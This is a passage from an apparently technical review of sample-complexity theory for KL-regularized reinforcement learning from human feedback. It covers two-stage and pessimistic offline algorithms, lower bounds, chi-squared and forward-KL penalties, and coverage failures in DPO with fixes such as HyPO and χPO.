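With η = 5, D² = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 2,500 and 500.

#### An answer missing from the first-stage data

The politeness example shows why the second round helps. The reward in that example gives one point for politeness and one for correctness, but the reference policy produces an answer with both only once in a million attempts. D² is about 4 and η is about 13.8, so η²D² is about 760. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, then 760 ratings give an estimate of the sum of the two points with a standard error of about 0.04, which is about half of 1/η. The estimate is this precise even though those ratings almost certainly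 include no answer that is both polite and correct.

The optimal policy gives the combined answer with probability one half. Errors of at most 1/η in each reward change the odds of that answer by a factor of at most e², so π̂₀ gives it between 12% and 88% of the time. The second-stage data therefore contain many examples of an answer that was almost certainly missing from the first stage, and the learner can check its prediction about that answer directly.

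The bound covers only the number of labels, not the number of responses generated. Computing π̂₀ requires the planning oracle, which Zhao, Ye and colleagues suggest approximating in practice with rejection sampling. This method draws responses from π_ref and keeps each with a probability that depends on its estimated reward. The expected number of draws for each response kept is the largest ratio of π̂₀ to π_ref, which is about 500,000 in this example if r̂₀ is accurate. Gradient training might find the combined answer with less computation, but the theorem does not cover gradient training.

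#### The size of the constants

The numbers 2,500 and 500 show how the bound scales but are not estimates of how many labels a developer would need. The proof requires m to be at least 128·η²D²·log(2N_R/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is linear in 100 features, the most that D² = 100 allows. At the precision the proof needs, the logarithm of the covering number N_R is then about 1,000, and the guarantee requires about 300 million first-stage labels. Researchers rarely minimize the constants in worst-case proofs, so a developer could need far fewer labels.

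### Additive and multiplicative dependence on coverage

Coverage affects only the first term of the two-stage bound, and this term does not depend on ε. Reducing ε therefore adds the same number of samples to the bound whatever the value of D². In the example with D² = 100, the first term is larger until ε falls below 1/(ηD²), or 0.002.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the local coverage coefficient C_loc, the largest probability ratio to π_ref for any policy within a KL ball. Each π_t is the regularized optimum for some bounded reward, so it lies in a ball of radius proportional to η. The squared error under π_t is therefore at most C_loc times the squared error on reference data. The lemma then gives a sample complexity of order C_loc·η/ε, where coverage multiplies the 1/ε term.

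The difference arises because D² limits the error at each response, while a ratio limits only the average error. The average error can be small under every policy in the ball even if the error is large on a response that all of them rarely give. A first round of data therefore does not guarantee that π̂₀ covers π_t up to a constant factor. Zhao, Ye and colleagues leave open whether an additive bound is possible under local coverage.

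The following table evaluates the bounds with η set to 5 and all three coverage coefficients set to 100, omitting constants and logarithms. The three coefficients would differ for a real reference policy, so the table compares only the forms of the bounds.

| Argument | Sample complexity | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older argument | C²/ε² | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Quadratic lemma with local coverage | C_loc·η/ε | 50,000 | 500,000 |
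| Quadratic lemma with two stages | η²D² + η/ε | 3,000 | 7,500 |

The additive bound requires strong coverage. Ji, Zhao and colleagues describe the assumption as strict and uniform, and note that the coefficient can be arbitrarily large. If rewards for different responses are unrelated, D² is at least the number of possible responses, so for long texts η²D² far exceeds the size of any real dataset. Like local coverage, D² requires data on bad responses, though methods for fixed datasets can weaken this requirement by lowering uncertain reward estimates.

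The algorithm needs only two rounds of labelling, which is a practical advantage because human labelling is slow and updating the model after every few labels takes a lot of compute. Zhao, Ye and colleagues contrast the algorithm with hybrid methods, which can need as many rounds as there are possible actions.

#### Comparisons instead of ratings

The same algorithm works with pairwise comparisons. The learner samples two responses to each prompt, records which one a labeller prefers, and fits the reward by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level, but this does not affect the bound because the exact formula for the loss contains only the variance of Δ.

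When rewards lie between 0 and B, using comparisons multiplies both sample sizes by e^B, which is about 2.7 at B = 1 and 22,000 at B = 10. The corresponding factor for ratings is only B².

### The lower bound

Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than the second term of their bound. For every ε below 1/256 and η above 4, there are problems in which every algorithm needs at least order

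min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·log N_R

samples.

The hard problem has M equally likely prompts with two possible responses each. The reference policy gives each response probability one half. One response earns an average reward of 1/2 and the other 1/2 + c, and labels are 0 or 1 with those averages. Nothing learned about one prompt helps with another. Distinguishing the two responses takes about 1/c² labels per prompt, or M/c² in total. A learner with too few labels can do no better than guess on many prompts. Splitting probability equally between the responses has a regularized suboptimality of

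(1/η)·log cosh(ηc/2).

When ηc is small, the loss is about ηc²/8. Setting c to order √(ε/η) makes the loss of order ε, and the number of samples needed, which is of order M/c², becomes Mη/ε. When ηc is large, the loss is about c/2, so c must be of order ε and the number of samples is of order M/ε². This problem has 2^M possible reward functions, so M is proportional to log N_R.

In this problem the reference policy gives no response a low probability, so the lower bound comes from the number of separate facts to learn. It shows that the η/ε term is unavoidable when ε is small, but not that the η²D² coverage term is necessary. The lower bound for comparisons has the same form without the factor e^B, so it does not show that this factor is necessary.

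*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) finds the same two rates in problems with several steps. The learner can request a sample from any state and action, so the result does not depend on coverage by the reference policy. The sample complexity is proportional to min(η/ε, 1/ε²), with further factors for the size and length of the problem. The loss becomes quadratic once errors in estimated long-term value fall below 1/η.

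### Simulations

Zhao, Ye and colleagues test their algorithm on synthetic problems with five possible responses and a uniform reference policy. Prompts are random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and each response's reward is the inner product of the prompt with a hidden vector. With comparisons as feedback, splitting the samples equally between π_ref and the intermediate policy gives a much smaller regularized suboptimality than drawing the same total from π_ref alone. The strength of the KL penalty also strongly affects how many samples are needed.

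These results agree with the theory but do not test its main claim about coverage. A uniform policy over five responses has a largest probability ratio of only 5, which is far smaller than the ratios for language models. Testing whether coverage enters additively would require varying D² while holding the rest of the problem fixed.

Liu tests the change in rate more directly, in a small decision problem with an effective length of 40 steps and four penalty strengths. Suboptimality first falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, and then as 1/N once N passes a threshold proportional to η². From 100 to 30 million samples per state-action pair, the measured suboptimality stays within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve.

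### What the fast rate means for plain reward

The faster rate applies to the regularized objective, which becomes easier to optimize as the penalty grows stronger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting r̂ to zero in the formula for the loss shows that the reference policy's regularized suboptimality is at most η/8. When η is below 0.08, the reference policy therefore meets a target of ε = 0.01 without any data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes the same point about very small η. But using the reference policy unchanged does not increase the reward.

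To convert the guarantee into plain reward, compare π* with a policy that draws from π_ref until it gets an optimal response. This second policy earns the maximum reward. Its KL divergence from π_ref on prompt x is log(1/p(x)), where p(x) is the reference policy's probability of an optimal response. Since π* has at least as high a regularized value, its expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most

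E_{x∼μ}[ log(1/p(x)) ]/η ≤ log(C_base)/η.

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave and C_base is the average of 1/p(x). *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives the same bound. A learned policy with regularized suboptimality ε falls short of the maximum expected reward by at most ε + log(C_base)/η.

To guarantee a plain-reward loss of order ε, a developer must therefore set η to about log(C_base)/ε. Substituting this into the two-stage bound gives

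D²·log²(C_base)/ε² + log(C_base)/ε².

The 1/ε² rate returns, and coverage again multiplies it. With C_base = 100, D² = 100 and ε = 0.01, η is about 460 and the two terms are about 21 million and 46,000. Liu likewise concludes that in problems with several steps, using regularization only to approximate the unregularized optimum brings back the slow rate. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that weak regularization has the same effect under forward KL.

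A developer can also weaken the penalty in stages by repeatedly making the latest policy the new reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows that t exact rounds at η produce the same policy as one exact round at tη, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Matching a very large η therefore takes many rounds at a moderate η. After t rounds, the loss is at most log(C_base)/(ηt).

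#### When a smaller η is enough

The bound log(C_base)/η is close to tight when many responses are nearly optimal. Suppose the best response has reference probability 0.01 and reward 1, while every other response has reward 0.98. The loss falls to 0.01 when π* gives the best response half the time, which requires η of about 230. Setting the general bound equal to 0.01 gives η of about 460.

For a question whose answers are either right or wrong, the general bound is much too loose. In the mathematics example at η = 10, the bound on the loss is 0.46, but the actual loss of π* is only 0.005. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a similar result for entropy regularization, which is KL regularization towards a uniform policy. On any fixed problem, the loss from regularization falls exponentially as the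 penalty weakens, at a rate that depends on the problem.

The learned policy's KL divergence from π* is η times its regularized suboptimality. So if π* is wrong with probability q, the learned policy is wrong with probability at most the larger of e²q and η times the regularized suboptimality. For an error rate of 1% in the mathematics example, η of about 11.2 and a regularized suboptimality of about 0.0009 are enough. With D² = 100, the two terms of the sample bound are then about 12,500 each, far below 21 million. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

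However, the gap in rewards makes this problem easy, not the KL penalty. Right and wrong answers differ in reward by a full point, so a learner can tell them apart once every estimate is within 1/2 of the true reward. Under the same D² coverage, this takes about 4D² = 400 samples, up to constants and logarithms. A learner that ignored the penalty and always chose the response with the highest estimated reward would then be right every time, and it would need no more samples to reach a smaller ε.

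## How much coverage does learning from a fixed dataset require?

A learner with a fixed dataset has only responses sampled from the reference policy, so it cannot run the second round of the two-stage algorithm, which samples from an improved policy. Suppose π* gives a certain response half the time, while π_ref gives it once in C samples. Reaching regularized suboptimality ε requires knowing that response's reward to within about √(ε/η), which takes about η/ε labels of the response. A learner that can collect new data needs only a rough estimate of the reward before it can request those labels directly. In a fixed dataset, only one label in C is for that response, so the learner needs about Cη/ε labels in total, and coverage now multiplies the 1/ε term.

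Zhao, Ji and colleagues note that removing the second round from the two-stage algorithm gives an offline method with sample complexity of order ηD²/ε. This method still requires all-policy coverage. Xiong and colleagues had already proved an offline bound that requires coverage of π* alone, but it grows as 1/ε². Zhao, Ji and colleagues combine the 1/ε rate with the weaker coverage condition.

### Lowering uncertain estimates

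Their algorithm, KL-PCB (KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits), has four steps:

1. Fit an estimate r̄ of the reward to the dataset by least squares.
2. For each prompt and response, compute an uncertainty penalty Γ(x,y) = β·D(x,y). D(x,y) is the square root of D²(x,y), and β² is of order log N_R/n, where n is the number of labels.
3. Subtract the penalty to get r̂ = r̄ − Γ.
4. Output the policy π̂ proportional to π_ref·exp(η r̂).

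With high probability, β bounds the root-mean-square error of r̄ on reference data, and D(x,y) is the largest factor by which that error can grow at one prompt and response. The error of r̄ is therefore at most Γ everywhere, so r̂ never exceeds the true reward and falls short of it by at most 2Γ. Deliberately underestimating uncertain rewards is called pessimism.

For example, suppose the reference policy splits almost all its probability equally between a decent response with reward 0.5 and a useless one with reward 0. It gives a third response, also with reward 0, about once in a million attempts. At η = 40, π* almost always gives the decent response, so C* is only 2. A dataset of 1,000 labels will almost certainly not include the third response. If rewards for different responses are unrelated, least squares can then assign it any reward between 0 and 1. If it assigns 1, the learned policy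 gives the third response 99.9% of the time and has a regularized suboptimality of 0.83.

Pessimism prevents this because the penalty is largest for responses the data do not cover. In a version of KL-PCB for unrelated rewards, a response with N labels gets a penalty proportional to 1/√N, and an unseen response gets an estimated reward of −1. The two common responses have about 500 labels each and equal penalties of about 0.2, which cancel in the comparison between them.

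The penalty depends on the prompt distribution μ, because D(x,y) compares errors with their average over reference data. In practice the learner doesn't know μ. For a closely related algorithm, Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper on forward KL that estimating D(x,y) from half the dataset and fitting the reward to the other half worsens the guarantee only by constant and logarithmic factors.

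### Why covering one policy is enough

The quadratic lemma bounds the regularized suboptimality by η·E_{π_t}[Δ²], where Δ = r̂ − r and π_t is some policy between π* and π̂. Without pessimism, π_t might favor responses that neither π* nor the dataset covers. Zhao, Ji and colleagues remove this problem by examining how the average squared error changes along the path from π* to π̂:

d/dt E_{π_t}[Δ²] = η·E_{x∼μ}[ Cov_{π_t}(Δ, Δ²) ].

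Under pessimism, Δ is never positive, so Δ² gets smaller as Δ gets larger. Their covariance cannot be positive, and the average squared error cannot grow along the path. In other words, moving from π* towards π̂ shifts probability away from the responses with the most severely underestimated rewards, which are also the ones with the largest errors. The average is therefore largest at π* itself:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·E_π*[Δ²] ≤ 4η·E_π*[Γ²] = 4ηβ²·D²_π*.

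Since β² is of order log N_R/n, KL-PCB needs about

η·D²_π*·log N_R/ε

labels. Older analyses of pessimism arrive at J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] instead. That bound also involves only π*, but it is linear in the error and so gives 1/ε².

A fast rate without an explicit coverage assumption doesn't strictly require pessimism. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues that uses the plain estimate instead, but with an extra factor of e^η. This factor is about 22,000 at η = 10, so the result is useful mainly when regularization is strong.

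KL-PCB also works with pairwise comparisons if the learner computes the penalty from the pairwise version of D². For rewards between 0 and 1, Zhao, Ji and colleagues again obtain a 1/ε rate under single-policy coverage.

### Why the factor C* is unavoidable

Foster and colleagues had shown that learning can require at least order C* samples, but their bound does not grow as ε shrinks. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that C* must multiply the 1/ε term. For any η above about 2.8 and any C* between 2 and e^(η/4), every offline algorithm needs at least order

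C*·min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·log N_R

labels on some problem with single-policy concentrability at most C*, once ε is small enough.

The hard problem has S equally likely prompts with two responses each. The reference policy gives the first response with probability 1/C and the second with probability 1 − 1/C. The first has reward 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, independently for each prompt, and the second always has reward 1/2 − log(C − 1)/η. The difference in reward almost exactly offsets the difference in reference probability, so π* gives each response about half the time. At η = 20 and C = 100, the difference in reward is about 0.23. A dataset with 10,000 labels for a prompt then has only about 100 for the first response, even though π* gives that response about half the time.

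The rest of the argument follows the proof of the earlier lower bound for a uniform reference policy, except that each prompt now has only about n/(SC) labels for its rare response. If δ is of order √(SC/n), any learner guesses wrong on a constant fraction of prompts, and the total loss is at least of order ηSC/n or √(SC/n), whichever is smaller.

Single-policy coverage is thus sufficient for the fast rate and, in the worst case, necessary. However, the upper bound measures coverage with D²_π*, while the lower bound uses C*. Particular problems can also be much easier than the worst case in the lower bound. In the politeness example with numerical ratings, for instance, D²_π* is far smaller than C*.

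### The answer for finite prompts and responses

Suppose there are S prompts with A possible responses each, and knowing the reward of one prompt-response pair gives no information about the others. Then D²_π* can be as large as SAC*, and log N_R is about SA, so the upper bound on suboptimality is of order ηS²A²C*/n. The lower bound is only ηSC*/n, because log N_R is proportional to S in the problem used to prove it.

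Ji and colleagues close this gap almost completely. They replace the general penalty, which has to account for the whole reward class at once, with one that depends only on how often each pair appears. A pair appears about n·μ(x)·π_ref(y|x) times, so its squared penalty is roughly the reciprocal of that number. The average squared penalty under π* is then

Σ_{x,y} μ(x)·π*(y|x) / (n·μ(x)·π_ref(y|x)) = (1/n)·Σ_{x,y} π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ SAC*/n.

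Multiplying by η, as in the quadratic bound, gives a suboptimality of order ηSAC*/n. Taking the square root, as in the linear bound, gives √(SAC*/n). Both bounds hold for the same learned policy. The first is smaller when η is below √(n/(SAC*)), and the second is smaller when η is above it. Expressed as a number of labels, the sample complexity is

SAC*·min(η/ε, 1/ε²).

Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match in both regimes up to logarithmic factors. For strong regularization, they construct a hard problem with many responses whose rewards are slightly above or below 1/2. The optimal policy spreads its probability over all of them, so the learner has to estimate every reward, and the losses from its mistakes add up.

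#### Why A appears under weak regularization

The factor A is more surprising when η is large, because the known optimal error without regularization is √(SC*/n), with no separate factor for the number of responses. The difference comes from how C* depends on ties for the highest reward. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over 300 responses, and 100 of them share the highest reward. A policy that always gives the same one of these 100 gives it with 300 times the probability that the reference policy does. But as η grows, the regularized optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to all 100 best responses, for which C* is 3.

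The learner still has to separate good responses from bad ones with about n/300 labels for each. The unregularized formula gives √(300/n), and the regularized formula gives √(300 × 3/n), which is the same up to a constant. So the factor A makes up for the smaller C* and does not mean that weak regularization makes learning harder.

For language models, A is so large that only the upper bound with D²_π* can be useful, because that bound allows for rewards that generalize between responses. Ji and colleagues leave open the exact sample complexity for linear and more general reward classes.

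#### A worked case

With one prompt, two responses, C* = 100 and n = 20,000 labels, SAC*/n is 0.01, so the two bounds are 0.01η and 0.1. They are equal at η = 10. C* is at most e^η, so C* = 100 requires η to be at least about 4.6.

| η | Error with 20,000 labels | Error with 80,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Quadrupling the data divides the error by four at η = 5 but only by two at η = 40. These values omit constants and logarithms, and at η = 10 they rely only on the upper bound. The matching lower bounds of Ji and colleagues apply only when there are at least three responses, and the earlier lower bound for two responses covers C* = 100 only when η is at least 18.4.

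One example with these numbers has two responses. The better one has reference probability 1/200 and a reward 0.53 higher than the other's. At η = 10, its probability under π* is 1/2. The dataset has about 100 labels for it, and with a failure probability of 5%, KL-PCB lowers its estimated reward by 0.42 and the common response's by 0.03. Even if each response's average label equals its true reward, the learned policy gives the better response only 2% of the time. The policy's regularized suboptimality is about 0.06, the same order as the bound.

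Plain least squares would do better on this problem, with an expected loss of about 0.01 if the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 1. Pessimism protects against overestimating a rare response, but here the only rare response is the one the policy should favor. KL-PCB is nearly optimal for the hardest problem with a given C*, but not the best method for every problem.

The constants in the proof are also large. With the same 5% chance of failure, the proof guarantees an error of 0.1 at η = 10 only after about 49 million labels.

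### What changes with other penalties

Reverse KL belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ f(w) ], with w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Reverse KL uses f(w) = w·log w, forward KL uses −log w, and the chi-squared divergence uses (w − 1)²/2. The larger the second derivative f''(w), the more strongly the penalty limits further changes once the ratio has reached w. If the estimated reward of a response rises slightly, its probability rises at a rate of about η·π_ref(y|x)/f''(w), before renormalization. The loss from a reward error is proportional to this rate times the squared error.

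For reverse KL, f''(w) = 1/w, so the rate is ηπ(y|x) and errors matter in proportion to the new policy's probabilities. Reference data weight errors by π_ref instead, so coverage is needed to bound errors under the new policy by errors measured on those data. For the chi-squared divergence, f''(w) = 1 and the rate is ηπ_ref(y|x), so reference data already weight errors in proportion to how much they matter.

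#### Strongly convex penalties

A function f is α-strongly convex if f''(w) is at least α everywhere. For such penalties, Zhao, Ji and colleagues bound the regularized suboptimality by (η/α)·E_{π_ref}[Δ²]. Least squares makes this average small without any pessimism, and the sample complexity is of order

η·log N_R/(αε),

with no coverage coefficient. They prove a lower bound of the same order.

However, the learner is now aiming for a different policy. Under the chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy is

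π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·max(0, η(r(x,y) − λ)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 1 + η times as likely as it was, whereas reverse KL allows a factor of up to e^η. The chi-squared target therefore needs less coverage because it stays closer to the reference policy.

In the mathematics question, where the reference policy is correct 1% of the time, the chi-squared optimum at η = 10 is correct 11% of the time. Raising this to 90% requires η of about 90, compared with 6.8 under reverse KL. More generally, a policy that draws from π_ref until it gets an optimal response has an average chi-squared divergence of (C_base − 1)/2. The chi-squared optimum can therefore fall short of the maximum expected reward by up to (C_base − 1)/(2η). For this bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, η must be about C_base/(2ε).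 The sample complexity of maximizing reward alone is then of order C_base·log N_R/ε², which again depends on coverage.

#### Forward KL

Forward KL has f''(w) = 1/w², which falls even faster than for reverse KL as the ratio w grows. A reward error on a response that has become 100 times as likely therefore has 100 times the weight it has under reverse KL. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove the first 1/ε bounds for this penalty under single-policy coverage. The sample complexity is of order η·C*·D²_π*·log N_R/ε for a general reward class and η·(C*)²·SA/ε for unrelated rewards, where π* and C* refer to the forward-KL optimum.

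Their algorithm also subtracts an uncertainty penalty, but the earlier proof does not carry over. Along the path from π* to π̂, the loss expression can rise or fall even when every estimate is too low. The new proof combines an exact formula for the loss with an upper bound on it and arrives at

(1/η)·E_{π_ref}[ z − log(1 + z) ], with z = 2η(r − r̂)·π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Pessimism ensures that z is never negative, so z − log(1 + z) is at most z²/2 and the bound is quadratic in the error. If r̂ were too high, z could approach −1, where the logarithm diverges.

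Nobody has shown that the factor (C*)² is necessary. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ηSA/ε for a uniform reference policy, so it does not show how the sample complexity depends on coverage. They also prove an upper bound of order C*·SA/ε² for the same algorithm, which is smaller than the fast bound when ε is above 1/(ηC*).

The next table compares the penalties on the mathematics question at η = 10, treating all wrong answers as a single response. The last column omits constants and logarithms.

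| Penalty | Weight on squared reward error | Optimal policy's chance of being correct | C* | Labels needed at the fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | π_ref | 0.11 | 10.9 | 20/ε |
| Reverse KL | π | 0.995 | 99.6 | 2,000/ε |
| Forward KL | π²/π_ref | 0.90 | 90 | 162,000/ε |

Each row measures ε against a different objective, so the table does not rank the penalties.

Forward KL causes another problem because, unlike reverse KL, it allows the learned policy to give responses that the reference policy never gives. Suppose π_ref always gives one response, which has reward 0, and a second response has reward 1. At η = 10, the forward-KL optimum gives the second response 90% of the time. But the learner cannot estimate the second response's reward from data sampled from π_ref, unless the reward of one response helps predict the reward of another. The theorems therefore assume that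 π_ref gives every response some positive probability, or they restrict the learner to responses that π_ref can give.

### Numerical experiments

Zhao, Ji and colleagues test their predictions for reverse KL and chi-squared penalties on three kinds of problem. The simplest are the two-response problems from their lower-bound proofs. Averaged over 100 trials, the regularized suboptimality falls roughly as 1/n under both penalties. Worse coverage raises the error under reverse KL but not under chi-squared. When they vary the curvature strength α while keeping αn fixed, the error stays stable, as the theory predicts.

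The second test uses linear rewards with 100 responses and 20 features. One reference policy is uniform, and the other two put 90% and 95% of their probability, respectively, on a small group of the worst responses and spread the rest evenly. As the dataset grows, the errors for the three policies stay a consistent distance apart under reverse KL but eventually nearly coincide under chi-squared.

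The third test uses MNIST images of handwritten digits as prompts and the ten possible digits as responses. The researchers compare a uniform reference policy with one that answers "0" half the time and guesses uniformly otherwise. Under reverse KL, the choice of reference policy makes a considerable difference for small datasets, but the difference disappears as the data grow. It disappears sooner under chi-squared.

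The MNIST result is weaker evidence for a multiplicative effect of coverage. If coverage multiplied the error by a constant, the two curves would stay the same distance apart on the plot's logarithmic scale. The test also varies coverage very little. The largest possible probability ratio is 10 for the uniform policy and 20 for the other policy, while a language model that rarely solves a problem can have ratios in the millions.

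## Does the KL penalty protect against reward errors on poorly covered responses?

KL-PCB lowers its reward estimates wherever data are scarce. Most fine-tuning methods instead fit a reward to the dataset, use it without adjustment, and rely on the KL penalty to keep the model away from responses whose reward was estimated wrongly. Song and colleagues show that this protection depends on how a method applies the penalty, and that it can fail completely under DPO.

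### A failure that DPO's loss does not detect

DPO treats (1/η)·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) as the reward that a policy π implies, up to a constant for each prompt. Song and colleagues consider one prompt with three responses. The reference policy produces only the first two, so the third never appears in the dataset, and the regularized optimum π* never produces it.

Another policy might give each of the first two responses e^(−ηs) times its probability under π*, for some small s. Its implied rewards for those responses are too low by s, so the average squared error on reference data is s². The leftover probability, 1 − e^(−ηs), goes to the third response. At η = 10 and s = 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0001, but the policy produces the third response 9.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so its regularized objective is minus infinity.

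The DPO loss is even less sensitive to the problem. It depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of two compared responses, so lowering both by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. A policy that gives the third response 99% of the time can have the same DPO loss as π*. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for Identity Preference Optimization, a related method with a squared loss.

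The counterexample shows that a very poor policy can fit the data, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Real language models also give every response positive probability, which keeps the objective finite. If π_ref and π* both gave the third response probability 10^-12, the policy above would have a regularized suboptimality of about 0.23. Still, when Song and colleagues trained DPO on a synthetic problem with unrelated rewards, the average probability of responses outside the data rose.

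### What bounding the reward changes

Song and colleagues prove that if the reference policy covers every policy, DPO's regularized suboptimality is at most of order C_all·√v. Here C_all is all-policy concentrability, and v is the average squared error of DPO's implied rewards on reference data.

Song and colleagues prove a better bound for methods that fit an explicit reward model and then maximize the regularized objective using fresh samples, as PPO is meant to do. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R' and R', the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2ηR' (2R'/β in the paper's notation). Its suboptimality is therefore at most of order C_loc·√v, where C_loc is the local coverage coefficient for that radius. They conclude that reward-model methods need weaker coverage than DPO, and suggest that this is one reason reward-model methods often perform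 better.

However, the comparison limits the outputs of the explicit reward model but not the rewards that DPO implies. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-model method could fail in the same way if its estimate for the third response were unbounded. They defend limiting only the reward model by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize its outputs, and that DPO has no natural equivalent.

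The gap would close if DPO's implied rewards for any two responses to a prompt differed by at most 2R'. The ratio π/π_ref averages 1 over reference responses, so it is at most 1 for some response and would then be at most e^(2ηR') for every other. The KL divergence would be at most 2ηR', the same radius as before. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs only local coverage if it searches only among policies within that radius. The gap therefore comes from the limit on rewards, not from having a separate reward model. In practice, enforcing this limit on responses absent from the dataset requires sampling from the model during training, which PPO does and DPO does not.

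With finitely many responses, the proof that DPO needs all-policy coverage applies only when C_all is infinite, meaning that the reference policy assigns zero probability to some response. A bounded reward model also offers limited protection. In the previous section's example, a single overestimate within the range from 0 to 1 made the KL-regularized policy give a worthless response almost every time. This is consistent with the theorem because C_loc is about a million in that example.

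### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Song and colleagues base an algorithm called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) on their analysis. HyPO subtracts a multiple of KL(π‖π_ref) from DPO's objective and estimates this term from responses sampled from the current model, which need no labels.

A 2024 experiment compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, using the small open models Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B. GPT-4 judged the summaries. With the larger model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49.0, compared with 44.4% and 69.0 for DPO. With the smaller model, the win rate was 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each method over three runs. HyPO took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO, and its win rate remained below published results for PPO.

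They also trained Llama 3 8B for general chat. The model scored 8.10 on the MT-Bench test before this training, 8.09 after HyPO and 7.75 after DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. HyPO also penalized long responses in this experiment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL term.

The measured divergences are far too large for the theory to explain the results. KL divergence is an average log ratio, so a value of 49 means that some summary is at least e^49, or about 10^21, times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. C_loc is at least that large, so the bound is uninformative unless the reward model's average squared error is below about 10^-42. HyPO's results support using fresh samples to control KL, but they are not evidence that local coverage caused the improvement.

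*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* builds on HyPO. Like HyPO, its online method learns preferences from fixed comparisons and uses fresh, unlabelled samples to limit KL, and its guarantee assumes local coverage. The paper reports improvements over existing direct alignment methods on several newer model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The method also uses a different loss on pairs of similar responses, so an improvement over DPO can't be attributed to the fresh samples alone.

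### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

If a policy gives a response with probability q, that response contributes q·log(π/π_ref) to the KL divergence. The other responses can reduce the total by at most q. If the KL divergence is at most κ, the ratio π/π_ref can therefore be as large as about exp(κ/q), as Song and colleagues point out. With κ = 1 and q = 0.01, this bound is about e^100, or 10^43.

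The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Write

C(π) = E_{x∼μ, y∼π}[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ]

for this average ratio. The chi-squared divergence is (C(π) − 1)/2. It also determines how much a reward error Δ can grow, since the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|Δ| ≤ √( C(π)·E_{π_ref}[Δ²] ).

To compare the two divergences, suppose a learned reward is wrong by one point on a single rare response and correct on all others. The average squared error on reference data then equals that response's probability under the reference policy. The table shows the largest average error under any policy whose divergence from the reference policy is at most 1.

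| Average squared error on reference data | Largest error within KL 1 | Largest error within chi-squared 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.095 | 0.0014 |
| 10^-12 | 0.043 | 0.0000014 |

Making the squared error a million times smaller reduces the worst case a thousandfold under the chi-squared limit, but only by about half under the KL limit.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence to modify DPO. With w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO's loss contains log w. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces it with

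w + log w.

This corresponds to penalizing the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared term protects against reward errors, and the KL term keeps every probability positive. With a chi-squared penalty alone, some probabilities can be zero, and the formula that recovers a reward from a policy then fails. The guarantee holds for any weight on the logarithm greater than 0 and at most 1.

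The added w term limits how far the policy can move from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio of their probabilities is at most 1 + η, as under a pure chi-squared penalty.

#### The single-policy guarantee

The theorem measures plain reward and lets the reader choose a comparison policy π_c. It assumes that both responses in each comparison come from π_ref, that the class of candidate policies contains the optimum for the mixed penalty, and that implied rewards are bounded. With a suitable η, χPO then comes within ε of the expected reward of π_c after about

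C(π_c)·log|Π|/ε²

comparisons, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The bound also contains a factor exponential in the range of rewards, as is usual for the Bradley–Terry model. It does not require the reference policy to cover any policy other than π_c.

Let π̂ be the learned policy, and let v now be the average squared error of estimated reward differences on reference data. The proof compares the learner's possible overestimate of the reward of π̂, about √(C(π̂)·v), with the penalty, about C(π̂)/(2η). The overestimate grows as the square root of C(π̂) and the penalty grows linearly, so the overestimate exceeds the penalty by at most about ηv/2, however poorly the data cover π̂. C(π̂) can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence, so a KL penalty can't cancel the error in this way. KL-PCB therefore needs its separate uncertainty penalty.

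This leaves the error for the comparison policy, √(C(π_c)·v), plus its penalty of about C(π_c)/(2η). The best η balances this penalty against ηv/2 and gives a total of order √(C(π_c)·v), but it depends on C(π_c), which developers don't know. Setting η without knowing C(π_c) gives a weaker bound, with C(π_c)² in place of C(π_c).

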